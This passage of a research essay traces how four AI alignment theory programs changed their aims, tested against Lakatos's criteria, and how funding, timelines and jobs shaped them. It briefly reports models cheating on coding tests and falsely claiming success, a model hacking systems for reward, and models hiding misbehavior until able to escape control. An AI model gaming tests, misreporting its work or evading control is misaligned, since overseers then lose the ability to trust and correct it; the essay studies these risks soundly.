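If evidence changed the four programs, some of their experiments must have been able to contradict the theories behind them. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge this for a whole line of research instead of a single theory.

### Lakatos's test of a research program

Lakatos was responding to Karl Popper, who held that scientists should reject a theory once observation contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains why Lakatos found this too strict. If the Earth goes around the Sun, as Copernicus proposed, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly during the year. Nobody could detect the shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus, but astronomers kept his theory, and in 1838 they detected the shift with better telescopes.

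In Lakatos's account, a research program has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a set of auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observations. For example, to predict where a planet will be tonight using Newton's laws, astronomers must also assume the masses and positions of other bodies. When a prediction fails, they revise those assumptions and keep the laws.

This could protect any theory forever, so Lakatos added a condition. A program is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict when a comet would return, and it returned as predicted. A program is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or if its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers, he said, explained every failed prediction after the event.

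A prediction counts as new only if rival theories and common sense don't make it too. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos requires a theory to have confirmed content that its predecessor or rival lacks. A degenerating program can recover, so any verdict on programs this young is provisional.

Each of the four has something like a hard core:

- heuristic explanations: every surprising behavior of a computation has a reason
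- shard theory: training builds motives that depend on the situation
- natural abstractions: many kinds of mind learn the same concepts
- developmental interpretability: when structure forms in a network, the shape of the loss around its parameters changes

### Four experiments compared

The table compares one leading experiment from each program. For natural abstractions, the evidence comes from other researchers' networks, because Wentworth and Lorell have not published their own convergence experiment.

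| Experiment | Predicted in advance | What would have counted against the theory | Baseline | Effect on the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare outputs of language models | Presuming independence would give usable estimates down to one in a billion | Nothing clear; a failure would count only against the method | Best constant guess; searching for inputs that trigger the output | None directly |
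| Maze network | Cheese that looks close attracts the network even if the path is long | A single goal, with only path length mattering | Always guessing "cheese"; an agent that counts only steps | None |
| Representation convergence | Different networks learn the same concepts | Networks that predict the same things equally well but share no concepts | None that separates the world's influence from that of human-made data | None so far |
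| Stages of in-context learning | Training stages marked by the local learning coefficient (LLC) match real changes | Most stages showing no change in structure or behavior | Measures based on the Hessian | "Phase transitions" became "stages" |

Wu and Hilton had a theoretical reason to expect their independence-based method to work. They chose a budget of 2¹⁶ runs because pairing the results would give 2³² combinations, enough to estimate probabilities of one in a billion. To avoid tuning their methods to the test, they developed all of them on four kinds of input and finalized them before testing the other four. The results were similar on both sets. The test was fair, and the method beat the constant guess but lost to the search for examples.

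It is less clear that the experiment could have tested the theory. ARC accepts that any particular heuristic estimate may be wrong. For example, ARC considers the share of numbers below 2³⁰, about a billion, that have an even number of prime factors. A simple estimator gives each number a 50% chance, independent of the others. If the numbers turned out not to be independent, ARC would expect some argument to explain why, and the estimator could then use that argument. A bad estimate therefore shows only that some argument is missing. Lakatos would have allowed this, as long as researchers went on to find the missing arguments.

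Outside researchers Parulekar and Liu diagnosed the method's fault on rare outputs. The method splits each activation into two parts that are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. For example, if X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y is X², the two are uncorrelated, but anyone who knows X also knows Y. Rare extreme values in the activations can similarly leave the two parts dependent. ARC's theory would suggest correcting for this dependence, but Parulekar and Liu went back to a form of sampling. The winner in their comparison depended on the scoring rule, so a future test would have to choose the rule beforehand.

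The maze experiment is the strongest candidate for a test of a new prediction. Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether straight-line distance to the cheese influenced the network's behavior. Mini and colleagues then reported this effect, which shard theory predicted but the rival idea that the network was an efficient path-finder did not.

The effect later turned out to be less certain. Straight-line distance and path length are strongly correlated (0.89), so their influences are hard to separate. When the team repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. The team then described its evidence for the effect as weak, and Turner wished it had not been a headline result. The network's design might also explain such an effect without shard theory, since its convolutional layers combine information from neighboring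 parts of the picture.

Other influences were stronger. The network was more likely to go for cheese near the top-right corner, where the cheese had always been in training. Shard theory would lead one to expect this, but the team had noticed the pattern in videos before measuring it. The team also described a fairly simple agent with fixed preferences that might explain the two best-supported effects. They doubted that this explanation would hold up in a detailed comparison, but they hadn't made one.

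It is also debatable which results would have counted against shard theory. The team had expected to find two goals, the cheese and the corner, and at first dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later decided that the network's goals were richer than that. This was easy to reconcile with shard theory, which allows any number of shards.

A reader asked why an activation that tracks the cheese should count as part of a motive instead of a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that a motive must be made of parts that are not themselves motives, and that changing the network's representation of the cheese's location also redirects its cheese-seeking. That definition is reasonable, but a network with only one goal would also need to track its target, so finding such an activation doesn't favor shard theory.

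Wentworth stated the natural abstraction hypothesis three years before Huh and his colleagues published evidence that different neural networks represent data in similar ways. But many people with no theory of abstraction would also have expected this of networks trained on similar human-made data.

A failure to find shared concepts would be hard to interpret too, because the tools for finding concepts are unreliable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, different teams that mapped the concepts inside the same AI reported different results. An apparent mismatch between two networks may therefore come from the tools rather than from a real difference in the networks' concepts.

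Hoogland and colleagues set the boundaries between stages of in-context learning by smoothing the LLC curve and using a fixed rule to find where it was nearly flat. But they looked for matching changes only afterward, and such a search can succeed even with arbitrary boundaries. Suppose someone cuts training at random points and tracks four independent measures, each with an even chance of changing noticeably in any stage. Each stage then has a 15 in 16 chance of showing at least one change. A comparison with random boundaries would show how much better the LLC's boundaries match the changes.

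Hessian measures did not reveal clear boundaries between stages in the regression model. This supports using the LLC to detect them, but it doesn't show that Bayesian transitions cause the stages. Hoogland and colleagues describe the connection to Bayesian learning as an analogy that guided their method and still needs an explanation.

Some of the programs faced harder tests than these four experiments. The Bayesian switch from pentagons to hexagons and the fall in ARC's errors as random networks got wider both confirmed numerical predictions. These results count as novel facts in Lakatos's sense, although they concern small or untrained networks. Shard theory and natural abstractions have no comparable numerical success.

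### What the failures changed

Of the four programs, developmental interpretability most clearly changed its claims in response to results. Its researchers stopped insisting on sudden transitions and narrowed their claims about the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent.

Both revisions made the theory easier to satisfy. Lakatos would accept such revisions only if the weaker theory then predicted something new. It did in the bracket experiment, where Wang and Murfet correctly predicted how added strings would change a model's behavior. They mispredicted one effect on the LLC, perhaps because they changed the data too much. That explanation is an auxiliary hypothesis, which smaller changes could test.

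The heuristic explanations program mostly changed its methods and its choice of problem. After the study of rare outputs, the Alignment Research Center moved from language models to random networks. It attributes the move to the lack of a standard for a good estimate, not to the study's result.

After sampling did best on deep networks in ARC's contest, the organizers chose shallower, wider networks for the next round. ARC's theory gave a principled reason to expect trouble with deep networks, but switching to shallower ones did not solve that problem. ARC has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection for now, though no experiment refuted it.

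The written forecasts in the maze project show how opinions changed. Turner at first gave a 60 percent chance that adding or subtracting activations could quickly change what a language model values. This fell to 35 percent when other vectors failed on the maze network, then rose to 65 percent after further results and the discovery of related work. But these forecasts were about a technique, and shard theory could be true or false whether or not the technique worked. When steering failed to improve Gemini's benchmark scores, Turner moved on to another method.

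In 2025, Turner withdrew one of the theory's arguments about reward. The evidence that prompted this came from the way companies now train language models, not from the maze team's experiments.

In the natural abstractions program, the failed calculation about bacteria and the disappointing image editor changed what Wentworth worked on. But the main improvement to the theory, its extension to finite systems, addressed a mathematical weakness rather than an experimental result. The central hypothesis was kept after every failed experiment. Keeping it may have been reasonable each time, since the experiments relied on rough methods and shortcuts, but this also means that the program's own experiments hardly tested it.

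Learning from evidence therefore explains the changes in developmental interpretability well and those at ARC in part. It explains Turner's choice of methods better than it explains what happened to shard theory, and it explains little about the natural abstractions program after the work on bacteria.

### What current models can teach

The simplest argument for experiments is that theorists can go wrong for years without noticing, as ARC did with cumulant propagation. In a 2023 April Fools' post, Turner made the serious argument that if a theory is correct, researchers should be able to find evidence for it today, and that people should check how well they can predict current results before they try to predict what a superintelligence would do.

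This assumes that later systems will resemble current ones. Christiano thinks they will. He thinks his 2016 description of what he expected powerful AI to look like fits the systems of 2026 well, and he suspects that AI will change less between now and broadly superhuman AI than it did in the past ten years.

Results don't always carry over even among today's systems. Astral Codex Ten reports that methods for analyzing deliberately simple networks failed on real language models. A feature that researchers had labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. Using such features for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, generally worked no better than simpler methods. These failures are a reason for caution about conclusions drawn from a maze network or a transformer with 3 million parameters. They are also a reason to run more realistic experiments,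 since researchers discovered the problem by trying their methods on larger models.

More capable agents may also work differently. One reader of the maze results thought researchers could learn little about smarter agents from such a weak network. The reader predicted that as agents improve, treating them as pursuing a single goal will become simpler and more accurate than describing them as a set of shards, perhaps before they reach human level. Researchers can test this without a superintelligence by training stronger agents on the same mazes.

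The failures that worry alignment researchers most are harder to study in advance. If a model behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape control, earlier tests will not show the failure. Wu and Hilton hoped that low probability estimation could help. Developers would choose a range of inputs wide enough to include any situation the model might face after release, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Wu and Hilton's experiment covered only the choice of a single token, which a developer could filter out. They acknowledge that the behaviors people fear probably involve long outputs or plans carried out in the world.

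Wentworth's broader objection is that researchers neglect important questions in favor of ones with quick, measurable answers. The maze team openly preferred speed. "Who cares about a lit review or some fancy theory," its members wrote, when they could try something interesting immediately. The approach produced the cheese vector and the later work on steering, but shard theory still has no agreed formal definition of a shard. That fits Wentworth's objection, but nobody knows whether the researchers would have found a definition if they had spent the time on theory.

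Resolution wants theory and experiments to check each other. Its founders think most safety methods at AI companies are reactive, meaning that they work but give no principled insight into when they will fail. The founders don't trust theory alone either, because their own theories will describe simplified systems, so even a formal proof will leave doubts that an experiment could reduce.

They expect this double check to matter most when AI systems do much of the research, because people will need ways to tell real progress from work that only looks like progress. If a false result has a one in ten chance of passing each check, and the checks fail for unrelated reasons, it has a one in a hundred chance of passing both. But a theorem and an experiment that are both about random networks could agree perfectly even if the method fails on trained ones.

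Resolution's plan partly addresses this. Its researchers intend to prove that certain training methods are safe under stated assumptions, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

Christiano doubts that watching current methods break down will suggest how to fix them. He thinks a model that hacks into a company's systems to earn reward may not differ in any conceptually interesting way from one that tries to take over a government, because the second could be a smarter model doing the same kind of thing. If so, researchers can learn about later failures by studying current models, but they would learn less from the later failures themselves, which would be more serious cases of a kind of problem they already knew.

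He concludes that some people, but not most alignment researchers, should look for new methods before the existing ones fail. He believes he undervalued scientific understanding in 2016, and now thinks it should make up the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort reserved for the most promising new methods.

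## Short timelines, funders and careers as causes

Experimental results explain much of the change in developmental interpretability, but less of the change in the other three programs. Short timelines, grants or jobs might explain the rest.

### What the researchers said about time

Turner moved to empirical work at the end of 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and later named the pace of AI as one of several reasons. Timaeus launched in October 2023, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, but Timaeus (2024) gave a scientific reason for its early experiments, the need to check singular learning theory (SLT) against realistic models. The founders may also have felt short of time, but that is only an inference from the dates.

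Only Turner's account gives the speed of AI progress as a reason for starting experiments. Urgency also poorly explains ARC's return to random networks in 2025 and Wentworth and Lorell's decision to keep working on foundations.

### Who paid, and for what

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The other large source of money for theory is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs with governments, companies and charities.

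| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Open Philanthropy | $16.6 million | Alignment projects working with deep learning systems |
| After March 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1.25 million | General support for ARC |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1.56 million | Operating expenses of Timaeus |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million planned | Call for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research |
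| 2025–26 | Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 projects, many in mathematics and other theoretical fields |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving | $160 million | Founding of Resolution |

Pressure toward experiments is easiest to see in 2021, when Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment research. Only projects that worked with deep learning systems were eligible, which excluded purely theoretical work. It offered up to $1 million over two years. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists the recipients, who included university researchers such as David Bau at Northeastern and Roger Grosse at Toronto.

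But the same funder was also paying for theory. It first supported ARC in March 2022, more than two years before ARC's study of rare outputs. Open Philanthropy then recommended another $1.25 million over two years as general support, which funds an organization as a whole rather than a particular project. The 2025 grants to Timaeus were for operating expenses, so they were not tied to a research method either. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) describes giving early grantees "a lot of flexibility". The published purposes of these grants fit that description, though funders may remember themselves as more generous than they were.

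Smaller donors may have had more influence on how Timaeus presented its work. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus' application on the crowdfunding site Manifund, says the organization had enough money for six months and wanted enough for about a year. Timaeus offered to apply its research to "immediate, real-world safety concerns" and eventually to develop safety tests based on an understanding of the model. It had originally aimed to find out whether developmental interpretability was viable. The need for money may have led Timaeus to emphasize practical uses, but it was already running experiments.

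Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered grants, typically of $50,000 to $5 million. In the accompanying guide, now published by Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy said it preferred thorough experiments to mathematics "wherever possible" for questions about current language models. Applicants who wanted to study theoretically what networks tend to learn had to check that real networks did not commonly violate their claims. This is the closest the funding record comes to a requirement for experiments. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for foundational research on agency, which it described as more appealing than tractable.

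Yet the call also argued for theory, pointing out that people trust nuclear power plants and rockets because of validated theories rather than trial and error. It listed ARC's problem of estimating rare outputs among its preferred topics for researchers with a strong theoretical background. The guide favored extrapolating from activations over improving importance sampling, even though sampling had done better in Wu and Hilton's tests. It also suggested studying how real training differs from the idealized limits in SLT. Both lines of research were older than the call, so the funder was following researchers here.

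The Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, went further toward theory. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute chose areas because it thought the safety community underrated them. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for a proof of a formal version of ARC's no-coincidence principle, and for algorithms that estimate rare outputs, even ones far too slow to use in practice. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether the local learning coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty.

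More than 800 research teams applied, and the project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. One grant, described in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, funds work by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford on a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution. Such a method could help researchers working on theories like SLT, who struggle to determine how closely ordinary training resembles Bayesian sampling.

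The project's terms may still favor experiments over proofs. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the project normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. Milestones are easier to plan for a series of experiments than for a proof that nobody knows how to begin. The money is also less dependable than a permanent fund. UK AISI first said that a second round would open in summer 2026, but later, in *The Alignment Project*, it called a similar program that year unlikely.

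No published grant to ARC or Timaeus is known to have required experiments. Funding for shard theory and natural abstractions is harder to trace, so any claim about how grants affected those programs is a guess.

### A large grant for theory

Resolution's founders announced it in June 2026 as Sequent. They renamed it two weeks later because, Resolution said, they had discovered a slightly older startup with the same name. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, leads it. The other founders include Jacob Pfau from UK AISI and Murfet and Hoogland from Timaeus. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, in groups whose directors would largely choose their own research and hire their own people.

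The founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. In July, Resolution announced that Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far, had agreed to give it $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the research needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation. The grant is about a hundred times the size of the funder's January 2025 grants to Timaeus. It is also about 13 times the $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

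This grant is hard to reconcile with the idea that funders simply push researchers out of theory. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever and names shorter timelines as a reason for giving more money faster. In this case, urgency led to more funding for theory. Coefficient Giving also took 12 days to approve $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medalist, start an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

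The founders announced their plan before they announced any funding. Some of these theorists had helped decide where money should go before they asked for it themselves, since Irving's team ran the Alignment Project and chose neglected theoretical areas for it.

Funding for theory grew along with funding for the rest of the field, so one grant doesn't show that funders now prefer theory. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026 to technical safety, security and building up the field, compared with $168 million in 2024. Its staff also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which is known for work on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

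Money also influenced Resolution's form. The founders wanted a single large nonprofit partly because it would be easier to fund and could afford the security that AI companies might demand before sharing unreleased models. They expected more donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's initial public offering. Money helps explain Resolution's size more than it explains its interest in theory, which Murfet and Irving already had.

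### When AI can do the mathematics

Resolution's founders also argue for theory on grounds that did not exist in 2022. By early 2026, AI coding agents could run experiments, and frontier models were solving open mathematical problems. The founders cite the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which AI had recently disproved. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

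Short timelines can be a weaker reason to choose experiments over theory if AI speeds up research. Suppose researchers have three years, and a useful experiment takes one year while a useful theory takes ten. They should choose the experiment. But if AI makes both kinds of work five times as fast, the theory takes two years and becomes worth attempting. The experiment also gets faster, but they already had time for it.

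The founders also think theory makes it easier to use many AI agents at once. An agent told to improve a model's score on a safety test may raise the score without making the model safer. A proof gives people a better way to reject bad work. Resolution values one proof at roughly a thousand experiments, and even an incomplete proof at hundreds.

But research also requires choosing which theorems to prove, and the founders suspect that choosing good definitions is the hardest part of mathematics. They wrote that models lacked the judgment of the best human researchers. To improve the models' judgment, they plan to bring experts together and collect data on the experts' choices. Much of the remaining work is ordinary engineering, such as having a model from one family check the work of a model from another.

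A month before the launch, Irving and Pfau had helped write a detailed warning about such plans, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026). The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe, producing an overall estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own. It argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the AIs doing the research are not deliberately sabotaging the work.

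They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a test reveals about safety. Nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers rely on indirect measures such as honesty tests. If developers train automated researchers to win human approval on these tasks, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that people miss. Automated researchers may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

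Combining many results is also difficult. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a one in ten chance of being false, they could all be wrong together one time in ten. Similarly, in ARC's circuit example, two gates that seemed independent shared an input. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse, since copies of a model share weights and training and can produce far more studies than people can read.

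In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers might not be able to correct their errors in time, because one overconfident estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Models from early 2026 already gave reasons for concern. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 percent of the time.

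Bowkis and colleagues discuss two solutions and find problems with both. Developers could train AI on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. For instance, learning to predict the results of existing honesty tests might help a model design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the training may not help. Alternatively, developers could divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check, as in AI debate, where a human judges an argument between two AI systems. Some of the smaller judgments would still be hard, and existing methods cannot properly combine judgments whose errors are related.

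This analysis partly supports Resolution's preference for theory. It counts proving a mathematical result among the tasks with clear standards, so people can check it more reliably than most research. But someone still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real model, and there is no clear standard for that judgment. Resolution acknowledges these concerns and says it isn't confident that automation will work in time.

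### Jobs and training programs

Jobs may have drawn researchers toward experiments more steadily than grants did. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that AI companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs their best models and a lot of computing power. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project so that outside researchers could explore other ideas, including theoretical ones. Under this division of labor, a theorist who joins a company will probably end up doing experiments.

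Resolution's founders are more critical of the same tendency. They think safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. They argue that researchers who join a company with a promise of freedom to try something else might still get drawn into urgent work on current models. The founders were competing with these companies for staff, which gave them a reason to make this argument, but OpenAI's account of its own strengths supports their view.

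They also stayed independent so they could speak out if they found only obstacles to alignment. Clark praised this independence in *Import AI 461*, even though he co-founded Anthropic.

The shard theory researchers' later careers fit this pattern, since Turner went to Google DeepMind and Cloud to Anthropic. But Turner had chosen experiments before joining DeepMind, so company work can't have caused the original change. It could help explain why the research stayed experimental and why so much of it addressed problems that AI companies already had.

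Pay may also have attracted people. In 2025, Timaeus advertised research and engineering jobs at $70,000 to $140,000 a year. Resolution promises to pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but says it will not match the shares that leading AI companies offer.

Training programs tend to favor experiments for a different reason. MATS, where Turner and Cloud mentor new researchers, gives most trainees only a few months to produce results. For their group, MATS looks for people who can program, have worked on machine learning projects and can write up their results as a paper. Trainees meet their mentors every week but mostly work things out for themselves. A trainee can more easily test a new way of steering a model than define a shard, which the theory's founders have not managed to do. Of the 11 other groups on the MATS page that lists Turner and Cloud's group, six are labeled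 "empirical" and one is labeled "theory".

This is an inference from how the program works, and Turner didn't give it as a reason for the change. Mentoring doesn't always lead to experiments, since Wentworth has trained researchers while continuing to work mainly on theory.

Resolution may do little for beginners who want to work on theory. It plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders admit that recruiting senior researchers could unintentionally reduce opportunities for younger ones.

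### Groups that chose differently

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations, responded to the same rapid progress by making public communication and policy its top priority in 2024, ahead of both theory and experiments. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

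A member of MIRI's communications team said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before" (MIRI, 2024). A lack of money does not seem to have forced the change, because MIRI had about two years of reserves at the end of the year (MIRI, 2024).

Turner and MIRI both did less theory as AI advanced, but MIRI did not expect experiments to solve the problem in time either. How researchers respond to a short timeline therefore depends on which kinds of work they think can still succeed.

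Vanessa Kosoy kept working on mathematics. Kosoy's group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), is developing a theory of agents that could eventually be used to prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy asked donors on Manifund for money to hire a third researcher, but the request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, raised nothing.

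This is some evidence that pure theory can struggle to find money, but it was a single request on one small platform. UK AISI's list of open problems includes one from Kosoy's agenda, which is to find a way to favor simple hypotheses that still lets a computer calculate efficiently. ARC also received general support while its work was almost entirely theoretical. A shortage of money can limit how many people work on a theory without making them switch to experiments.

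## What became of the original aims

Funding and short timelines do not explain many of the changes. The remaining possibility is that researchers gave up foundational aims without having found them unachievable. Comparing each program's first statement of its aim with its latest shows how far the aim changed and whether the researchers acknowledged the change.

| Aim | First statement | Latest statement | Outcome | Announced? |
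|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic explanations: explain trained networks | 2022: formal arguments for why a computation gives its result | 2026: find explanations and use them to "define a better loss function" | Kept | No change to announce |
| Heuristic explanations: elicit latent knowledge | 2021: training strategies that work "even in the worst case" | 2026: anomaly detection, the planned route to this, is "optional" | Postponed | Yes |
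| Shard theory | 2022: explain how rewards in training produce values | 2024: "broadly correct", but better called a frame | Postponed | Yes, nearly two years later |
| Natural abstractions | 2021: understand agency, then "ambitious value learning" | 2025: understand agency and abstraction, then find "a good alignment target" | Narrowed | Yes |
| Developmental interpretability | 2023: detect phase transitions and prevent dangerous values from forming | 2026: "not aiming at a complete understanding", but at higher confidence | Narrowed | Yes |

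### ARC's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, with a plan that depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation. For example, if simulated billiard balls gathered on one side of the table instead of spreading evenly as expected, Christiano thinks people could nearly always work out why. He thinks a trained network differs from such a simulation only in being far more complex, so he considers this bet very likely to succeed.

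The second bet is that explaining a behavior is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent finds much more complicated behaviors, and Christiano hopes it could also find their explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search. He gives this less than even odds. The mathematical record may make the bet look better than it is, since people probably pay more attention to patterns they can explain. Some patterns are hard to explain, such as the Hadamard conjecture, for which ARC's researchers found no simple argument.

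Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work unnecessary. ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use it to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks success would cut the risk of an AI takeover "by a lot", but he expects ARC's work over the next few years to reduce it only slightly, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If success halved the risk, a 10 percent chance of success would lower it from 20 percent to 19 percent. The reduction he expects is smaller, presumably because someone might succeed even if ARC did not do this work now.

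He calls the plan a backup in case existing methods break down. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Few alignment theorists have given outsiders a timeline for judging whether a program is working.

ARC introduced its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge as part of a plan for "solving alignment in the worst case". Christiano and his coauthors hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either have made significant progress toward a solution or have a clear sense of why the problem was hard. In its 2024 overview, ARC said it was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in that report.

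Michael Winer of ARC, speaking only for himself, listed five ingredients of the current plan in June 2026. One is a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. Another, marked "optional", is mechanistic anomaly detection. But a function that scored only the camera pictures would give a high score to a perfect fake diamond left by a thief. Unless the scoring function can avoid this mistake, the plan will need mechanistic anomaly detection.

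Christiano still believes that explanations will help developers define what they want by its causes instead of its appearance. He says ARC has spent little time on this original aim recently because the main bottleneck is probably finding explanations at all, a problem ARC hasn't yet solved.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) ambitions have also grown at times. In mid-2024, its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* described ARC's research as combining the study of networks' internals with formal verification, to check that a network would not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. A critic of ARC's 2024 overview asked for a "less ambitious" version that would improve the assumptions behind existing analyses, without treating one approach as the foundation of a universal theory. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique it had read since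 starting work on heuristic explanations. But the plan ARC defended against Matolcsi's objections in 2026 was more ambitious than its 2025 plan.

*Heuristic explanations*, an outside review's entry on ARC's program, still listed the worst case as the program's target in 2025. But the result ARC has proved for wide networks is about an average over random parameters. A method can do well on that average and still fail on a particular network that training has made deceptive.

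### Turner's verdict on shard theory

In October 2024, Turner called shard theory "broadly correct". Turner and Pope had never got far into its most interesting parts because they had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions. Turner also thought that stating the theory's claims as propositions would have made mistakes easier to notice.

Turner also faced a scientific difficulty. He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and agents trained in simulated games, but language models came first. The motives of a network that looks for cheese are fairly easy to guess, but Turner found it harder to say which shards make up the "motivations" of a chatbot such as Gemini. Shard theory still seemed a productive way to think about language models.

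Turner was harsher about his earlier theorems that treated reward as an agent's goal, and sometimes fantasized about retracting one of the papers so that it would stop misleading people. Since he was this willing to disown old work, he would probably have said so if he had come to think shard theory was wrong.

The continuing search for trainees to formalize shard theory suggests that the aim is postponed, though a postponed aim that nobody works on for long enough is hard to distinguish from an abandoned one.

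### Wentworth's five-year forecast

In the first version of "The Plan" in 2021, John Wentworth proposed to sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency" and then build an AI that correctly learned human values and acted on them. He gave this a better than even chance of working in time, although his median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was only 10 to 15 years away. He thought that even partial progress on foundations would be more valuable than anything else he could do, so he would change strategy only when AGI was about 18 to 24 months away.

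His confidence depended on his expectation that, within about five years, researchers would go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and a set of tools. He thought his planned "abstraction thermometer" might bring this about. Those five years are ending. At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell described natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory". They gave no new odds to compare with those of 2021.

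*The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) changed the plan's final step from learning human values to finding a good target among an AI's own concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 update explained that Wentworth had originally aimed at values because he thought they were strictly harder than corrigibility, so a solution for values would cover both. The new plan allows an easier target. Wentworth announced the change in the opening lines of the 2023 version and repeated it in *The Plan − 2025 Update*.

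A less visible change concerns what Wentworth called selection theorems, which would explain why training and evolution tend to produce systems with certain properties, such as being made of separate modules. In 2021 he expected these theorems to provide most of what the program still needed after its work on abstraction. The 2025 update does not use the term, but it includes a closely related question, how patterns in the world get "burned in" to trained and evolved systems. That question belongs to the less developed half of the program. The second stage of the 2021 roadmap has hardly begun, though a reader could easily miss this without comparing the two documents.

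One reader of the 2025 update complained that progress seemed small given how close Wentworth had said he was. That is a criticism of his forecasts, and perhaps of his method, rather than a charge that he abandoned his original aim. Wentworth is still pursuing the foundational question, but the work has taken longer than he predicted.

### What Resolution does not promise

Timaeus widened its aims before it joined Resolution. In early 2025, it described two long-term uses for singular learning theory (SLT), which were "reading" the structure inside a network and "writing" that structure by choosing the training data. In the most ambitious case, it expected to read a network's program, including loops and error correction, from the shape of its loss landscape. It also hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in frontier models within 6 to 12 months. One project would use SLT to check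 whether a model had passed a test by memorizing answers or by learning something general.

Resolution's founders say that a very complete account of deep learning would make some alignment problems trivial, because researchers could use the training data and the optimization process to rule out certain outcomes. They aim only to improve on current understanding. They think SLT might identify the "knobs", meaning when to intervene in training to influence a model most, but that it can't determine on its own how to set them. For that, they hope to use methods such as AI debate, which help people judge what a model should do.

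Resolution aims to prove asymptotic guarantees for training methods such as debate, under assumptions about how training behaves. Under such a guarantee, the chance of unsafe behavior becomes tolerably low given enough training time and data. Asymptotic guarantees exist for some simple reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to prove them for neural networks. Debate might have a safe equilibrium, in which neither AI gains by arguing dishonestly, but that is useless if practical training never reaches it. The assumption that training will reach it could easily fail, and Resolution hopes learning theory will show which equilibria training can reach.

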